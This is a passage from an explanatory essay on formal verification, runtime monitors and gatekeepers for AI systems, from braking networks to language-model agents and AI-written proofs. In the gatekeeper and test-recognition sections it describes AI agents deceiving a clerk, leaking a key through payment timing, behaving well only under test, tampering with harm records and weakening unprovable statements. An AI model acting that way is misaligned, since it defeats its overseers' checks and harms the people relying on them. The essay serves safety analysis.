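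- both cars stay in one straight lane and neither reverses or exceeds the speed limit
- the controller runs at least once every T seconds
- the car can always brake with at least a stated minimum force
- the cars start far enough apart for a collision to be avoidable

ModelPlex used the proof to derive a condition on the network's three possible actions: brake, keep the same speed, and accelerate. The researchers used this condition to verify the network in advance, and then to monitor and shield it.

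Before anything could be verified, the case study's simulator turned out not to match its written specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but under the simulator's default settings, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and accelerate.

They therefore trained a new network whose actions matched the specification. Verification found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulating one example from each region produced 538 crashes with ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Braking would have prevented all 538. The cars in front had rarely braked hard in training, so the network had not learned to respond.

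In another 1,000 simulated runs, the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had only the minimum braking force. All runs started from states in which a collision could be avoided.

| Controller | Runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% |
| Network with a monitor that overrides unsafe actions | 0% |
| Network with a shield that picks its most preferred safe action | 0% |

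The researchers then trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency stops by other cars. It had no crashes in 1,000 such runs. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and examples from them led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that proof is valuable over testing, since a developer could easily have accepted the network after 1,000 runs without a crash.

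In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, the crash caused by the network remained.

The mismatch also affected the shield. The method they used is meant to restrict the network only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, because the proof doesn't apply otherwise. But the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check so that the shield stayed on whenever the car was in a state the proof covers. They also widened the range of permitted speeds, because speeds in the simulator sometimes exceeded its own limits.

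That was probably the right decision, and the shield then prevented every crash. But because the full check was relaxed, the absence of crashes is a test result and does not follow from the theorem. With any model monitor, a strict model sets off the alarm constantly, and people turn the monitor off or loosen it. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million, at ten checks a second, means an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving.

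### Rejecting actions that a plausible theory predicts are harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that assigns probabilities to models instead of discarding them outright. The system considers a list of theories, each of which predicts the observations and the chance of harm from an action. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The system rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a chance of harm.

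To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.05 and the limit on harm is 5%:

| Theory | Current probability | Share | Kept? | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.2% |
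| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 90% |

The probability-weighted average prediction is 4.3%, so a system that used the average would allow the action. The proposed check rejects the action because of theory C.

The bound is as follows. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and choose α smaller than δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

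true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted by any theory the system keeps

The proof uses a supermartingale, as do the bounds on failure probability for certificates. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its current probability does not increase on average. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δp is therefore at most δ. While that probability stays above δp, the theory's share is larger than α, so the system keeps the theory, and the highest prediction is at least as high as the true theory's. The data don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when the system's actions affect what it observes.

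The check depends on p being greater than zero. Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a theory that starts at zero, however much evidence supports it. If every theory on the list assumes a dry road, they may all predict that braking at 43⅓ m is harmless, and the check will allow it even if the road is wet.

Even when the true theory is on the list, the bound can require extreme caution. If that theory's prior is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, so the system has to reject an action because of a theory that is almost certainly false.

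Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns and learns how much reward each one gives, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. With α close to zero, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Since p is 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, so the settings that allowed a useful amount of reward probably had no guarantee.

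As with the shield, limiting the risk of each action still allows the total risk to grow. Even a check that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions with a limit of 10%, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Later papers extend the proposal to more capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using such a check on the actions of another AI system and switching to a simpler, more limited system if the check rejects an action. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) replace the most pessimistic plausible theory with a single predicted probability. Their system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The guarantee is relative to what the data and the prior justify believing, and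 the paper leaves open whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards. The paper consists of arguments and proofs and adds no experimental evidence beyond that from the game.

These checks help only if refusing to act is safe. In the game, the agent stops when the check rejects every action. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft in flight or a surgical robot halfway through an operation needs a fallback designed and verified for that situation.

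### Differences that leave no trace

A monitor calculates its output from measurements, so it gives the same output in any two situations that produce the same measurements, whatever method it uses. Suppose two cars have identical sensor records, but one has a corroded brake hose that will burst the first time the driver brakes fully. Until the hose bursts, a monitor can stop both cars or neither. Telling the cars apart before then requires a new measurement, such as a pressure test in a garage.

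The monitor also does not detect harm involving something outside the model, such as the van behind the braking car. Full braking satisfies every condition that ModelPlex derives from that model, and a fallback that brakes fully may even cause a rear-end collision.

Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem that more data cannot solve. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot show which is correct. If an AI system disables the recording, the data then support the wrong theory. Before that happens, the proposed check keeps both theories if α is small enough, so it can reject the first attempt to tamper with the records if the correct theory classifies tampering as harm.

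## Applying the method to general-purpose AI systems

The neural network for motorway driving that Prebet and colleagues verified chose among three actions. An agent built on a large language model may book flights, edit databases and write to customers. Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal with such systems in mind. Many critics accept formal verification for software but doubt that it can be applied to these agents.

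### What changes with a language-model agent

When a policy has only three possible actions, a verifier can examine each one. A language model writes text one token at a time, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it can write 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token texts. Some texts are commands that a computer will execute, and others are sentences that a person will read. The verifier doesn't have to check every text individually, but someone has to write a formula that separates the acceptable texts from the rest.

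That formula needs variables, and there is no agreed list of them for a general-purpose agent. Two variables, the gap and the speed, describe the braking car well enough. When an agent deletes a file, the consequences depend on whether a backup exists, who needs the file and whether a court has ordered the company to keep it. An engineer can add a variable for each of these and still omit another that matters. The agent's surroundings also include people who respond to what it writes, and a coarse model of those people leaves out the agent's ability to persuade them.

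The network is also far too large to verify in this way. Most of the proofs described earlier about a policy and its environment involved a few hundred neurons. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. He is right about proofs of any broad claim about how such a model behaves.

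The physicist Max Tegmark suggests a way around the problem in another talk, *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network learns a task, then a second program extracts the learned algorithm and rewrites it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. He and Ziming Liu did this for binary addition, using an automated method to turn a trained network into a Python program. They proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

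Unlike addition, which can be specified exactly in one line, "give sound medical advice" has no exact specification. Tegmark expects most of a large model's parameters to store facts, which would leave a much smaller set of algorithms to verify. A proof about those algorithms could show that the system reasons correctly from its stored facts, but if a stored drug dose is wrong, the system will still recommend the wrong dose.

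### Proving the policy or checking each output

An engineer can check what the network proposes, as a shield does, instead of analysing the network itself. ARIA's programme uses "gatekeeper" for a framework that lets a powerful AI system act only through verified checks. Omohundro favours a version in which an untrusted AI system supplies a plan, a program or a design together with a proof, and a trusted program checks the proof before anyone uses the result. Tegmark points out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 350 lines of Python.

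Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The specification requires it to pay only accounts on an approved list, and at most £10,000 a day. If T is the total paid so far today, the checker allows a payment of p only if the account is on the list and T + p ≤ 10,000. The total starts at zero, and no permitted payment takes it above £10,000, so the limit holds for any sequence of proposals. The proof is the same length whether the agent has ten parameters or a trillion, and it holds even if the agent is trying to steal.

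The proof assumes that the agent cannot make payments by another route or edit the list of approved accounts. It also does not examine the agent's own behavior. The agent could write to a clerk, pretend to be a supplier and ask the clerk to add an account to the list. If the clerk did so, every payment to that account would meet the specification.

An agent can also misuse whatever freedom the specification leaves. If it makes 100 payments a day and can choose among eight time slots for each, each choice can encode three bits. That is 300 bits a day, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key to anyone who can see the payment times.

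Checking actions one at a time can also lead to a bad outcome even when every decision follows the rules. Suppose an agent is moving a passenger to another flight. It cancels the old booking, which the checker allows, and then the checker blocks the new booking because the fare is too high, leaving the passenger with no flight. A checker can prevent this by examining the whole plan in advance, but it then needs a world model that predicts fares and seats several steps ahead.

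*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, reports that in one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Two later benchmarks showed the same pattern. Runtime monitoring was the only approach in the survey with clear evidence that companies had put it into production, and its guarantees cover one step or a few.

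### Systems that recognise a test

The main argument for the method is that testing cannot rule out failures that are very rare or that a system hides, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test.

Suppose the braking network also receives the date and has learned to ignore obstacles from 2028 onwards. It passes every road test in 2026. A verifier that allows any date must cover 2028 too, so it cannot return "yes", and it may find the failure as a counterexample. The network cannot behave better during verification than on the road, because the verifier bounds its commands for every input in the model at once, including all the inputs the network would treat as real driving.

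But the engineer may have fixed the date at 2026 to make the proof easier. The verifier then returns "yes" even though the car crashes two years later, because the proof rules out hidden failures only for inputs that the world model contains. Szász and colleagues used a gap of this kind to build networks that misled verifiers.

Nobody can yet produce the proof over all inputs for a language model, so this advantage over testing remains theoretical. Checking outputs gives more modest protection, but it already works. If an agent behaves perfectly in tests and then proposes a payment to an unlisted account, the checker refuses the payment as it would for any other agent. But an agent that can tell which situations the checker's model omits can wait for one of them to misbehave.

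Tegmark argues that because testing is weak, trying to prevent harm from a superintelligent adversary is not enough, and harm has to be physically impossible. He would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without figures for their side effects. The comparison is weaker than he intends, because drug companies get those figures by testing a sample of people in clinical trials, and nobody proves a drug safe from the laws of physics.

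### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds says he supports formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He mainly objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, so using one hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing the harms they worry about and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

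Defenders reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. This reply applies to threat modelling too, since explaining why a harm wouldn't happen requires some beliefs about the world. But it only partly answers the objection, because explicit assumptions can still be impossible to check.

Verifying a policy against a world model helps if it replaces a hard question with an easier one. For the braking car, it replaces a question about a neural network with one about tyres, which an engineer can answer on a test track. For a general-purpose agent, it replaces a question about one system with a question about everything that system might affect, which is probably harder. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He says this would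 require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

He also doubts that verified tools could replace general-purpose AI. He expects ordinary software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that a user could easily turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Both points seem right. They count against a plan in which everyone agrees to use only verified tools, but not against verifying the tools people do use.

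Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on, against attacks by AI systems, a narrower aim than his critics sometimes assume. A commenter on Dickson's critique objected that a hostile system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge. The designs he hopes for would eventually require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous. Meeting that requirement is as much a political problem as a technical one, because people could refuse to use even a proven infrastructure.

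### Proofs about symbols

The first limitation in Dickson's critique is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He argued that, at best, we will get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing system's design for errors under every permitted input. This did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of all missions have failed. If both figures applied to a new mission, removing every software error would reduce its chance of failure from about 50% to 40%. He adds that there is still no proof that self-driving cars won't crash, despite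 the lives at stake and the large amount of money invested in them.

This limitation is logically correct, since any guarantee relative to a model needs this extra premise. But it is too sweeping as a forecast, because some models approximate the world much better than others. A barrier certificate has no time limit, and it can rest on an assumption about the wind or the brakes that engineers have measured with a wide margin. Dickson's description fits a language-model agent working among people much better than it fits a drone.

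The gap between symbols and the world is smallest in computing, because a program already consists of symbols and manufacturers design processors to follow published rules. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real machines, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew. This is good evidence that a proven guarantee can hold against a determined adversary, but it concerns the helicopter's software, not whether the helicopter can crash.

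### Proofs written by AI

Dickson's fourth limitation is that help from AI will come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but thought the hardest work was building models and writing specifications, which come first. He argued that human experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so AI at the level of a human expert would not change much. He thought only superintelligence would, and that the danger would already be present by the time it was available.

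AI systems' ability to write formal proofs has improved very quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a community effort in 2024 to produce such a proof and expected it to take years.

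In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned 239 of them into theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas verifying seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years.

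*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) reports proofs about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. One proved property is that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read past messages. A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification. Other agents then search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if the proof assistant Lean confirms that it establishes the approved specification. The system is a working gatekeeper for claims about code, but it does not control actions in the world.

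Nobody has to trust the AI systems that wrote these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People can therefore use a very capable but possibly unreliable system to search for proofs and rely on a small program to check them.

Dickson argued that more experts would make little difference. That now looks wrong for proofs, where speed and volume have mattered a great deal. The argument is stronger for world models, which still depend on slow experiments.

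### What people still have to check

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the rules for how the processor executes instructions. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in 260 hours but would need more than 30 working years to read the proofs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and this is already happening.

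AI systems can write specifications too, but much less reliably. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI system had to translate a false statement into Lean:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ is 5 and 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false statement becomes provable. The contract that assumes every obstacle moves out of the way is worthless for the same reason. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% expressed the original statement.

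An AI-written world model can pass checks without matching the system it describes. On SysMoBench, which tests AI-written models of real software, leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When asked to model one particular version of the Raft protocol, Claude returned roughly the general description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the software. An agent rewarded for completing proofs may also weaken a statement that it cannot prove, so it matters that someone else approves the statement first, as in AlphaProof Code.

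Anthropic's choice of property avoided much of this difficulty, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. It is also a weak property, since a currency conversion library could get every amount wrong without crashing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. Specifications for a general-purpose agent would be far harder to write than any of these, and no existing test suite contains a definition of harm to people.

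Proofs that take little effort to produce can still make AI systems safer indirectly, by verifying the software around them, such as the sandbox an agent runs in or a program that checks its payments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that formal verification cannot remove every risk but can secure a large share of the vulnerable components. That seems a fair estimate. A proof that an agent cannot escape through a bug in its sandbox, for example, doesn't cover what the agent persuades its users to do.

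### Tying a proof to the machine

Dickson's fifth limitation concerns the claim that anybody could check a safety proof with little need for trust. Even if the proof is valid, a buyer can't easily tell whether it describes the actual machine, because the circuit board might have a defect or a hidden back door. Chatbot users see only text arriving over the internet. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would probably refuse and which could create security problems of its own.

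*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine the quality of formal evidence. Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not a different one. She says that several fields, including confidential computing, have relevant techniques that need further work.

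The recent software proofs close part of the gap because they cover compiled code. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) points out that a proof about the compiled file, unlike one about the source code, doesn't rely on the compiler having no bugs. A company can then connect the file to a running machine roughly as follows.

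1. The proof identifies the exact file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file.
2. When the machine starts the program, a protected part of its processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The user, who may be on another continent, checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

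Dickson's claim that a remote user has no way to check is therefore too strong, although the user has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the key is protected. The method also works only for digital parts, because a physical part such as a brake hose has no hash. Dickson is right that somebody has to inspect physical equipment in person.

A proof about a piece of software may not cover the version people use. The theorems about the libraries that Claude verified apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a model of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, so they run a different file compiled from the same source. Claude also fixed some bugs, and a proof about a fixed library doesn't cover copies without the fix. The proofs about Signal are much closer to what people use, because they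 apply to the library's unmodified code for the type of processor found in most phones.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million programme was the largest attempt described here to put Dalrymple's plan into practice. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It then aimed to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

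In November 2025 the agency cancelled the strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He had already thought he would probably select none of the applicants. The £18 million went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

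The agency later also dropped a planned funding call for applications to physical systems. Ammann's programme explained that the call was meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition, since customers already had the chat service.

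Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. She set out the new direction in May 2026. In her thesis, she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet. Under a 2026 funding call, some teams would build and verify security-critical components and others would attack them.

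ARIA said it changed course because AI had advanced faster than planned and because governments and companies seemed less likely to agree. It did not say that the method had failed. The new direction is sensible because models fit software best, and proofs about software have become the easiest to produce. But the cancelled call will not provide evidence on whether anyone can build a world model good enough to guarantee what a powerful AI system does outside a computer, which is the hardest part of the original proposal.

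Work on that question continues. The programme let its earlier projects on physical applications finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a verified backup among the later goals. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed an active project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, but the open funding was for cybersecurity.
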